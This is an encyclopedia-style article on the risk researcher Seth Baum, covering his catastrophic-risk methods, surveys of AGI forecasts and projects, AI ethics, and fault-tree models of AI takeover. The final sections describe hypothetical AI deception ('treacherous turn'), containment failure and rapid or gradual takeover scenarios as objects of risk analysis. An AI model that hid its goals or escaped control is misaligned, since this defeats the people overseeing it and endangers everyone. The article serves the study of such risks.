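# Seth Baum on superintelligence skepticism, AGI projects and catastrophic-risk strategy

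## Seth Baum and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Seth Baum is a New York-based researcher who studies events that could severely harm human civilization. He co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank, in 2011 and has directed it since. His subjects include nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid collisions, and he has published on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2011. On AI, he has surveyed experts and research projects, modeled how an AI system might take control of the world, and looked to the histories of tobacco and climate change for lessons about public debate over AI. According to his website (Baum 2026), he has also studied the condition of American democracy since 2025.

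### Career and founding of the institute

Baum trained in engineering before he turned to catastrophic risk. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists two bachelor's degrees from the University of Rochester, in optics and applied mathematics, and a master's in electrical engineering from Northeastern University, with a thesis on software for simulating electromagnetic fields. He then switched to geography because, as he said in Scientific American's *Evaluating the Risk of Events That Could End Civilization*, it let him "keep one leg in the science and engineering" and put the other in social science, policy and ethics.

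Baum completed his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in 2012, with a dissertation on discounting in climate assessment. Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the further away it is. Economists usually discount over time, so that a dollar of flood damage in 2100 counts for less than a dollar of damage today. Baum also worked on discounting across space. The choice of discount rate matters a great deal to anyone who studies catastrophes, because the loss of all future generations counts for almost nothing at a high rate but can outweigh everything else at a rate of zero.

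The institute began as a conversation between Baum and Anthony Barrett, a risk and policy analyst, at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, according to GCRI's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. They launched it the following year, before Baum had his doctorate. GCRI describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and operates as a project of a larger charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. Reflecting the institute's origins in risk analysis, Baum and Barrett break a feared event into the steps that would have to happen, ask how likely each step is, and look for actions that would lower the odds.

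### Terms

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do severe harm to human civilization as a whole, up to extinction. Researchers disagree about where "severe" begins. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) cite one definition that starts at the death of a quarter of humanity and another with a minimum between ten thousand and ten million deaths. They call these thresholds arbitrary and focus instead on the long-term path of civilization, above all on whether the survivors recover. They therefore disagree with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that extinction would be vastly worse than the death of 99 percent of humanity. He assumed that the remaining one percent would rebuild quickly. Baum and Barrett reply that if the survivors never rebuilt, the two losses could be of similar size, since Earth should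 stay habitable for roughly another billion years.

Baum's papers often use several terms for AI. Narrow AI works in one domain and fails outside it. An example from his early writing is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Superintelligence is AI that is much more intelligent than humans in all major respects. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and responds to input with text, including computer code.

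In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) uses "AI takeover catastrophe" to mean that AI systems take control of the world, so that people can no longer switch them off or decide their own fate, and then use that control in a way that results in catastrophe. This could happen without malice. For example, systems built to maximize economic production might automate the entire economy and leave most people to starve. Baum leaves AGI and superintelligence out of the analysis because, he argues, the danger depends on whether a system can take over, regardless of which cognitive milestones it has reached.

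### Risks that act on one another

Most work in the field concerns one risk at a time. The institute's founding idea was to study all of them together, in what Baum and Barrett call an integrated assessment. The basic questions are plain enough: what the risks are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them, and by how much. To compare actions, Baum and Barrett score each one by its expected cost-effectiveness:

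cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − P₁) × X ÷ C

P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe if nobody takes the action, P₁ the probability if somebody does, C the cost of the action and X the severity of the catastrophe. Because X appears in the score of every action, it cancels out when an analyst compares two of them, so the analyst doesn't have to put a value on the end of civilization. Baum and Barrett acknowledge that the formula treats all global catastrophes as equally bad, and that it is debatable whether X cancels if the loss is infinite.

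Connections between risks complicate the scoring, but they sometimes help. Nuclear war, an asteroid collision and a large volcanic eruption could each darken the sky and ruin harvests, so food stockpiles and alternative ways of growing food are useful against all of them. When one action addresses several risks, it also matters less which is largest. This approach is an awkward fit for a group that works on AI, because resilience is no use in a disaster that kills everyone at the outset, and Baum and Barrett count superintelligence among the few risks that might do so.

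In other cases, an action lowers one risk and raises another. Nuclear power, for example, can reduce climate change but add to the risk of nuclear war. The sizes of the two effects then matter a great deal, because the action does good only if it removes more risk than it adds.

Baum analyzed one such case at length, the use of nuclear explosives to deflect an incoming asteroid. These explosives are physically the same as nuclear weapons, so a planetary defense program might also affect the chance of war. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) assumed that space agencies would also have non-nuclear methods. Nuclear explosives would then add protection only against the largest and most imminent collisions, which are rare but extremely severe.

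The effect on conflict is less clear. Nuclear weapons would make a major war worse, but they may also deter one. Analysts therefore can't say with confidence whether the weapons raise or lower the overall risk from war, let alone how a deflection program would change it. Baum reached no firm conclusion, but in GCRI's summary of the same name he offers a low-confidence personal judgment that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk.

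In a 2021 follow-up, *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, Baum found that conflict between nuclear deflection and disarmament would become a concern only in future decades, if countries had far fewer nuclear weapons than they have now. Asteroids themselves could also start a war if a military mistook an exploding asteroid for an attack and "retaliated". The paper mentions seven past events that could have triggered this, including a 173-kiloton explosion above the Bering Sea in 2018, which the US military assessed as a possible nuclear event. Astronomers can reduce the danger by alerting governments when they detect an incoming object. Baum presented the work at a planetary defense conference in 2019, where the audience treated him as an expert on nuclear weapons, and then went to a UN conference on nuclear non-proliferation, where he was treated as an expert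 on asteroids.

The anecdote is good evidence that the two communities seldom talk. The studies give the cross-risk approach more modest support. They identified a hazard that falls between two fields and a remedy for it, but they couldn't settle the decision Baum had set out to analyze, even though asteroid collision is perhaps the best understood global catastrophic risk. Baum and Barrett place superintelligence among the least understood.

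The rest of Baum's work covers an unusual range of subjects. In *Publications*, he lists studies of refuges where a small population could survive a catastrophe, "winter-safe deterrence" (discouraging war without arsenals large enough to darken and cool the planet), and how contact with extraterrestrials might affect humanity.

### The great downside dilemma

Baum set out his general view of dangerous technologies in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014), which also mentions extraterrestrials. He defines a great downside dilemma as a choice about whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it works out and could destroy civilization if it doesn't. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is broke and sick with a disease that the money could cure might reasonably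 accept. So whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad life would be without the gamble.

According to Baum, humanity has faced such choices before. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the 1945 test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this exceptionally unlikely, and the test went ahead. In 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message toward stars 25,000 light years away, without knowing whether anyone who received it would be friendly. No reply can arrive for almost 50,000 years, so the outcome is still unknown.

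Baum's closest parallel to AI is stratospheric geoengineering, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles last only five or ten years, so the spraying has to continue. If a war or a pandemic stopped it, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were already in trouble. Baum thought it plausible that civilization could endure ordinary global warming but not this sudden rebound. In that case, he wrote, it might be right to accept the warming, however painful.

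An AGI that could design a more intelligent successor, which designed a still more intelligent one, might end up in control of the world. It might end poverty and pollution if its goals suited humanity, or kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else if they didn't. People could choose not to build AGI, but Baum sees several obstacles to that.

One is the size of the possible benefit. Suppose an AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the human population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population, as a multiple of the original, is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as without the AGI. With a 51 percent chance of success, it is 1.02 times the original. Baum asks whether humanity should accept a 49 percent chance of extinction for that gain, and he leaves the question open. His later paper with Barrett on integrated assessment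 begins with an ethics of maximizing expected value with no discount, and on these numbers that rule favors launching the AGI. If success meant ten times the population, the rule would favor launching at an 11 percent chance of success. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the rule, and Baum and Barrett acknowledge that not everyone accepts it.

Whether to launch an AGI also depends on the dangers of a world without it. If an AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but humanity otherwise has a 60 percent chance of dying out from nuclear war, climate change or something else, launching it reduces the risk of extinction. Applying this cross-risk approach to AI, Baum concludes that people who cut greenhouse gas emissions or improve conditions for the world's poor may also be reducing the risk from AGI, because people have less reason to launch a risky AGI when the world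 is in less desperate shape.

A nuclear weapon requires exotic materials, which governments can try to control, but an AGI might run on any sufficiently powerful computer. To be certain of abstaining from AGI, humanity might have to give up much of the computing its economy depends on.

The percentages in these examples are invented. Real estimates would have to come from risk models, such as the ASI-PATH model that Barrett and Baum published in 2017. Even with better estimates, the dilemma would still have the flaw of treating "humanity" as the one making the choice. In practice a company or a government would make it, and might collect much of the gain while everyone shared the danger. A less desperate world does little to restrain a developer motivated by profit. Baum partly concedes this when he says that the value of improving the human condition depends on how the AGI would come about.

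There may also be no launch to decide on. In one scenario Baum describes in his paper on LLMs, people hand over more and more of the economy to many connected AI systems. Each step brings real benefits, and by the time the danger is plain, people can no longer do without the automation. The 2014 dilemma fits a single powerful system that somebody switches on, but it is much harder to apply to a long series of small decisions, any one of which may look safe.

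### Size and funding

Baum has pursued this program with very few people. In GCRI's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 Updates*, he appealed for $1.5 million, enough to pay a leadership team of three for three years with a little left over for expansion. He already had $250,000 for work on AI. The core team peaked at five members in 2021–2022. In late 2024 Barrett left for a post in the US Department of Homeland Security but stayed on as a senior advisor, leaving Baum as the only member of the core team.

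"I take full responsibility for this," Baum wrote in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). He pointed to a "siloed environment" with more interest in work on particular risks than in the institute's cross-risk agenda, but added that he and his colleagues, who had considered disbanding, could have done a lot differently.

His funding record partly fits the complaint about silos. By far the largest source on his CV is the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation, which gave $975,000 from 2017 to 2022, all of it for AI, including $60,000 for interviews about AGI projects. In 2015, a $100,000 grant, which Baum attributes to the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, paid for a study of safe ways to develop superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $450,000 in more general support through the Survival and Flourishing Fund between 2020 and 2024, including one grant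 made jointly with the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for several smaller projects on emerging technologies and cybersecurity. These are minimum figures, since the CV lists only selected major items.

No AI company appears on that list, although Musk and Tallinn have both put money into AI companies. Most of the funders share a concern about catastrophic risk, so if their money influences the research, it probably favors finding that the risk deserves more study. In his 2024 paper on LLMs, Baum did call for continued monitoring, but he also concluded that the models of the time fell well short of what a takeover might require, and that aggressive regulation might be unwarranted until warning signs appeared.

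## Surveys of experts, AGI projects and AI ethics

### When experts expected human-level AI

Baum's research on AI began in March 2009, when he, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and the sociologist Ted Goertzel gave a questionnaire to 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington, DC. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Six others led research at independent AI groups or information technology organizations, two worked for major corporations, one was a nonprofit administrator and one was a software patent attorney. All but four did AI research.

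The questions covered four milestones: solving problems as well as a third grader, passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for human), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) list the median dates for a 50 percent chance as 2030 for the third-grader milestone, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. The median for superhuman AI was also 2045, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

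AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. Respondents were more sharply divided on superhuman AI. A blogger who read the answers off the published chart, in a 2010 post also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, counted eleven people who expected it by the 2040s and nine who answered "never". If that reading is right, the median of 2045 reflects the slim majority of believers over doubters and describes almost no individual respondent's uncertainty.

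The experts didn't agree on the order of the milestones either. In their magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) mention one who thought the Turing test was harder than Nobel-quality science, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass. Another pointed out that advances in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third grader.

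People who attend an AGI conference usually already believe AGI is feasible, so the sample probably leaned toward early dates. Müller and Bostrom provide a rough measure of this lean. In 2012 and 2013 they asked several groups when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median was 2040 among 72 people from two AGI conferences and 2050 among 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors. The groups differed much more on the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of that point, which the conference group put at 90 percent and the cited authors at 50 percent.

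So far, AI has reached milestones sooner than the 2009 median estimates. By late 2026, LLMs easily handle a third grader's schoolwork and can pass for human in short text conversations. AI systems have also proved famous conjectures in mathematics, which is arguably Nobel-quality work even though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Passing for human in short conversations may not meet the survey's Turing test milestone, because when respondents asked which version to consider, Baum and his co-authors suggested an hour-long test, since a chatbot might game a five-minute one. Still, the respondents were, if anything, too cautious, although they had good reason to be overoptimistic.

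The respondents were less accurate about how progress would come about. Asked to imagine $100 billion in funding (a typo made it $1 billion in some cases), they moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators. Most favored designs that integrated many techniques, but companies got LLMs by spending enormous sums on one family of techniques, large neural networks. The respondents' doubts about money look mistaken, though they may well have been sincere. Goertzel and colleagues thought they were, since the respondents themselves stood to receive the money.

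In the full journal article, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) concluded that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration. A sample of 21 is enough to support this modest conclusion, and later events have supported it further.

The questionnaire also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four experts put the chance above 60 percent in all three cases. The others' estimates ranged widely, and most of them thought the builder made a difference but disagreed about which was worst. Baum later used this kind of disagreement as an input to his risk estimates. It also raised the question of who was trying to build AGI, which he could answer without asking anyone for a forecast.

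### Counting AGI projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) identified 45 active projects. Earlier surveys had compared technical designs and picked out noteworthy examples, but Baum tried to list every project and record what mattered for policy. The list also contradicts the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that no AGI projects exist. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey and counted 72 projects across 37 countries.

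One reason to count AGI projects is a mathematical model of an AGI race that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. In the model, each developer can skimp on safety to finish sooner. The danger grows with the number of competitors, how strongly each prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and how evenly matched they are. The surveys therefore identified AGI projects and recorded each one's goals and size.

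To find projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues started from the 2017 list and what they already knew. They went through three years of the field's main journal and conference proceedings, consulted older technical surveys, followed up suggestions from readers, and ran keyword searches on Google, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a company database) and GitHub (a code-sharing site). They did most of this between June and September 2020 and searched only in English.

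A project qualified if it identified itself as working on AGI, or if it was trying to build something that people consider to be AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to have shown some activity in the previous three years. A blog post was enough, and a project that disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. Work on deep learning, the neural network method behind today's LLMs, did not qualify unless the developers explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that there was far too much deep learning work to examine each project, and that experts disagreed about whether it could lead to AGI.

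They kept a separate list of 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. They suspected that some of these projects used the term to attract attention.

Fitzgerald and colleagues read the public material on each qualifying project and categorized the project by type of institution, country, size, stated goals, availability of code, military connections and engagement with safety. Some of these classifications required little judgment, but stated goals required a lot, and they warn readers to treat those results more loosely than the rest. For example, DeepMind listed climate change as an application, which might reflect concern for people, nature or both. They classed it as humanitarian because DeepMind mentioned it in the context of helping humanity.

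### Did the field grow?

Baum counted 45 active AGI projects in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 in 2020, but nearly all of the increase came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found 25 projects that had been active in 2017 and that Baum had missed, which raises the 2017 total to 70. Thirteen of those 70 had stopped by 2020 and 15 new ones had started, a net growth of two.

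Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions were new search methods in 2020, and they produced 26 of the 39 projects added to the list. With only the old methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues would have added 13. Together with the 33 projects remaining from the first list, that would have made 46, compared with 45 in 2017.

Real growth may have been slightly higher than this suggests. Six of the 70 projects counted for 2017 had no public presence that year and only became visible later. The 2020 count could not include similar projects that were still working in private. Leaving the six out makes the comparison fairer, 64 against 72, and gives growth of about an eighth, which is still modest.

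The same correction applies to the figures on who runs the projects. The table gives the main counts for the original 45 projects, the 70 now known to have been active in 2017, and the 72 active in 2020, all classified by the 2020 rules. Some projects appear under more than one type of institution or goal.

| | Original 2017 list (45) | Corrected 2017 list (70) | 2020 list (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
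| In a private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In a public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| In an academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| In a government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Goal of advancing knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit goal | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Small (about five staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
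| Large (about 50 staff or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column lists many more private companies than the first, but most of the additional companies were already working on AGI when Baum did his first search, which relied heavily on academic literature and missed them. The number of academic projects did decline modestly, mainly because project leaders retired or moved on to other work.

### What the projects were like

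Fifty-three of the 72 projects fell into the two smallest size categories, with up to about 15 full-time staff, and some appeared to be one person's hobby. The four large projects were OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were attempts to simulate the brain, both based in Lausanne, Switzerland. Each of the four was more than 100 times the size of the smallest projects. All four were on the 2017 list, so that first search had missed many projects but none of the largest.

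Thirty-two projects had their headquarters in the US, five in China and four in the UK. American institutions took part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence, which Fitzgerald and colleagues took as a sign of cooperation more than rivalry. Nine projects had known military connections, mostly through grants for basic research. Two had none, and there wasn't enough public information to tell for the other 61. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no evidence of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but acknowledged that such a program would probably be secret.

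Eighteen projects had dedicated safety efforts, 12 acknowledged the issue without doing much about it, and four dismissed it. The remaining 38 had published nothing that allowed a judgment. In GCRI's summary of the same name, Baum describes three clusters: companies that are active on safety and want to benefit humanity, academics who are not active on safety and want to advance knowledge, and small companies that are not active on safety and have various goals.

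The contrast between companies and universities is weaker than these clusters suggest. Nineteen of the 42 purely corporate projects (45 percent) worked on safety or at least acknowledged it, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38 percent). One more academic project doing so would have closed the gap. The projects differed somewhat more by goal. Eleven of the 20 with purely humanitarian goals engaged with safety, compared with 4 of the 11 that sought only knowledge, though these numbers are also small.

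These findings rely on what projects chose to publish, which can be misleading. Forty-five projects belonged to companies, yet only three projects of any kind stated profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that many others were plainly trying to sell a product. Similarly, the 38 humanitarian mission statements are weak evidence that those projects would put humanity first when it cost them money. Some projects may also do safety work that they don't publicize, so the count of 18 could be too low.

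The total of 72 is a lower bound, since the search missed private projects and probably some that publish in other languages. It also counts a hobbyist's GitHub page the same as OpenAI. For someone worried about a race, the four large projects matter far more than the 30 small ones, but the small ones add more to the total. Fitzgerald and colleagues say that capability would be a better measure than size, but that public documents don't reveal it.

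### How the surveys look in 2026

The findings about where AGI development happens have held up best. Companies still lead it, many of the largest are American, and OpenAI and DeepMind are still among the leaders. Projects' stated intentions are still a poor guide to their commercial motives. However, the two brain simulation projects, which made up half of the 2020 survey's "large" category, have ended.

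The treatment of deep learning is the most outdated part of the 2020 survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out most deep learning work for practical reasons, and warned that the AGI landscape would look substantially different if these techniques could lead to AGI. Deep learning has since produced the most general AI systems. They found no AGI projects at Amazon, Apple or Alibaba in 2020, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Anyone repeating the survey today with the same rules would have to decide whether to include every company training a large general-purpose model.

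The hopeful view that the field is a community with shared goals is also less plausible now. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues could point to joint safety research by OpenAI and DeepMind, and to staff who moved among projects. The leading companies now compete for the same customers with models of similar ability. In Armstrong's model, closely matched rivals make a race more dangerous, so a few strong competitors could be more dangerous than many weak ones.

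GCRI's survey is also weak on China. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the Chinese government's AI initiatives were mainly about narrow AI. But according to *China’s Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), China's 2017 national plan names general AI as a key to dominating the field. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) had already compiled a "seed list" of Chinese work in this area in *China’s Advanced AI Research*. Their list is more recent than GCRI's but covers only China.

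### Nonhumans in AI ethics

In the data on goals, only four of the 72 projects expressed concern for animals or natural ecosystems. Two mentioned both, one mentioned only animal welfare, and one mentioned only ecosystems. The Human Brain Project, one of the four, proposed that simulated brains could replace animal testing. Five projects, including one of these four, hoped to benefit enhanced humans or machines, possibly including the AGI itself.

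In *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Andrea Owe and Baum examined academic research, published statements of AI ethics principles, and a selection of AI projects. They found that attention to nonhumans was limited and inconsistent, and that most of it came from a line of research on whether AI systems themselves have moral status. On his website, Baum calls this a "widespread neglect" by the field.

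Someone who writes that AI should "benefit humanity" without mentioning animals may simply be using a stock phrase, and isn't necessarily indifferent to them. But if developers build that goal into a powerful system, the system may follow it literally. An AI that values forests only for their use to people could have reason to clear them once people had found a substitute.

### Whose ethics should an AI follow?

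"Benefiting humanity" is vague. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that one project might take it to mean prosperity and another freedom or happiness. One response is to have the AI find out what people want. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004, in which an AGI uses its intelligence to work out what humanity wants from it. Supporters argue mainly that it seems fair for everyone, not just the designers, to have a say, and that nobody knows how to write the subtleties of human ethics directly into a machine.

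Baum uses the term "social choice ethics" for proposals that an AI should follow the combined ethical views of society. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objects that society has no single combined view for an AI to discover. Someone must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The AI can't settle these questions by consulting society, because it needs the answers before it can know what society thinks.

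The first decision is whose views to include. Children, future generations and animals all have a stake in what a powerful AI does, but none of them can answer a survey. Measuring views is no easier, because people's stated opinions often differ from their behavior, and both may differ from what they would think with more information and time.

Combining views is difficult even when everyone's opinion is known, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose an AI manages a region's farmland and can give priority to cheap food, wildlife or farmers' incomes. Three groups of equal size rank these as follows:

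- Group 1: food, wildlife, incomes
- Group 2: wildlife, incomes, food
- Group 3: incomes, food, wildlife

Two-thirds of the people prefer food to wildlife, two-thirds prefer wildlife to incomes, and two-thirds prefer incomes to food, so the majority preference is circular. If the AI compares the options in pairs and keeps the winner each time, whoever sets the order can choose the final winner without changing anyone's opinion. Incomes win if the first comparison is food against wildlife, food wins if it is wildlife against incomes, and wildlife wins if it is incomes against food.

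Baum builds on this point in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2025). He warns that people could manipulate the ethics of such an AI much as they manipulate voting in a democracy. Each of the three decisions has a political counterpart. Keeping people off the voter rolls changes whose views count, a loaded poll question changes how those views are measured, and control of the agenda changes how they are combined. An AI company could do the equivalent of any of these and still truthfully say that its system follows the views of society.

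A defender of social choice can best reply that the alternatives also require somebody to decide, and usually somebody less accountable. As an extreme example of what a designer might choose alone, Fitzgerald and colleagues cite the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis, who has suggested that a world of morally superior machines might be worth creating even if it meant eliminating humans. Humanity would reject that under almost any method of polling. Elections are open to manipulation too, and the usual remedy is to publish the rules and let people challenge them.

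This reply works well for questions on which nearly every reasonable method gives the same answer, such as whether an AI should kill everyone, but less well for contested ones. The treatment of animals is probably the hardest case. Animals vastly outnumber people, so counting their interests equally could overturn many human preferences, but if only human views count, animals depend on human sympathy. A vote among humans can't settle this fairly because it excludes animals.

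## Risk models of AI takeover

The ethics of an AI system matter most if the system becomes powerful enough to impose them on everyone. Well before ChatGPT existed, Baum and Barrett modeled how a hypothetical superintelligence might take control. In 2024, Baum compared real LLMs with a list of abilities that a takeover might require.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers use fault trees to work out how complicated systems, such as nuclear power plants, could fail. They put the failure at the top and work downward through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. For example, a reactor might overheat if the main pump AND the backup pump fail, and the backup pump might fail because it loses power OR a valve sticks.

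Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree of this kind for AI. They called it ASI-PATH, and the journal version followed in 2017. Their scenario begins with a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces a series of ever more intelligent successors (the "takeoff"), until one has enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Catastrophe then requires all of the following:

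- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains its advantage.
- People fail to make its goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nobody deters it from acting on them.

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not catastrophic in itself. If it is, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe.

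Some safety measures would act before a seed AI exists. Review boards could steer money away from risky projects, much as US health officials review research on dangerous pathogens, but they might miss secret projects or lack authority abroad. Other measures would contain an AI that is already running. Developers could confine it, for instance by allowing it only to answer questions, or have other AI systems police it. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with the AI, but only if the takeoff were slow.

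Safety research would work on the AI's goals. Barrett and Baum describe one camp that wants mathematical proof of safety before launch and another that would train the AI with rewards and punishments as it develops. Today's LLM developers are much closer to the second. Either approach could fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the code is faulty or an adversary interferes.

Barrett and Baum didn't know how many of these protections an AI would need, so they drew some of the gates as "AND/OR?". The type of gate can greatly change the risk. To use invented numbers, say developers build in safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of failing. If any one of the three is enough, protection fails only when all of them fail, which has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the AI needs all three, the chance of failure is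 87.5 percent.

### Turning a disagreement into numbers

ASI-PATH originally contained no probabilities. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy added some in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017) by comparing the views of Ben Goertzel, Baum's co-author on the 2009 survey, with those of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice an AI's bad intentions in time. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and shows its real goals once nobody can stop it. Goertzel thinks an AI of middling intelligence would reveal its intentions before then, because lies are hard to keep consistent. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". Discovering the problem early would make the AI easier to contain.

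Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom points out that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with anything like human values. Goertzel agrees that human values are difficult to learn, but doesn't think they are extraordinarily difficult for a machine that can learn other complex things.

Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because changing them would make them less likely to be achieved. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds might instead converge on shared values such as joy, growth and choice. He acknowledges that these values could be abstract enough to permit things people would find abhorrent.

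Baum and colleagues translated each position into a probability and weighted it by how convincing they found it. Bostrom and Goertzel did not supply the numbers.

| Condition | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
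| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The weighted probability that containment fails is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.55 for people failing to make the goals safe and 0.905 for the AI failing to do so. Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience, so the chance of catastrophe is

0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

Bostrom's positions alone give 0.51, and Goertzel's give 0.10. Even 0.10 would justify a great deal of precaution, so on these numbers the two men disagree less about policy than their arguments suggest.

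Baum and colleagues say they chose these numbers with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and that 25 percent could be too high by several orders of magnitude. For example, they thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain. If its probability were 0.1 (an invented figure), the total would fall to about 2.5 percent. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong.

Baum and colleagues put only 10 percent of the weight on Bostrom's view, the treacherous turn, partly because AI in 2017 could recognize faces but was far from able to outwit people with elaborate lies. LLMs have since become much better at deception. Raising that weight to 90 percent increases the total risk only from 25 to 29 percent, because containment is only slightly more likely to fail under Bostrom's view in the model. This probably understates the problem. An AI that hides bad goals is harder to contain precisely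 because its goals are bad, and a model that estimates the chance of bad goals separately from the chance of containment failure can miss this.

The model is more useful for showing how one precaution can undermine another. Strong confinement makes escape less likely, but it may also cut the AI off from the people it could learn values from. In an example with invented numbers, confinement lowers the chance of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.3 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.7. The product of the two then rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so the precaution slightly increases the risk. If developers give the confined AI a good record of human decisions and ethical debate, so that the chance of unsafe goals rises only to 0.5, the product falls to 0.15.

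In 2020 Baum wrote a reply to Beard and colleagues on how to quantify the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. According to his website, he found that the best methods are also the most difficult to use. ASI-PATH fits that description because its fault tree is hard to draw and even harder to fill with well-founded probabilities, which would require evidence that mostly doesn't exist.

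Asking experts is easier, but in his 2024 paper Baum warned that nobody may have expert-level knowledge of what future AI will do. Experts still gave estimates for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, putting the risk of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe about five times higher in a world of rapid AI progress than in one of slow progress. The comparison helps show how experts connect speed with danger, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

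### From hypothetical AI to LLMs

By 2024 Baum had real systems to examine, and he considered two ways LLMs might take over. In a rapid takeover, one system gains enormous abilities and defeats everyone who tries to stop it. An LLM's basic task is to identify the next token, a small piece of text, so Baum imagines one that kills everyone by turning the world's resources into a giant factory for doing this better. In the gradual takeover already described, people hand the economy over to many connected systems. Baum took this scenario from the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch.

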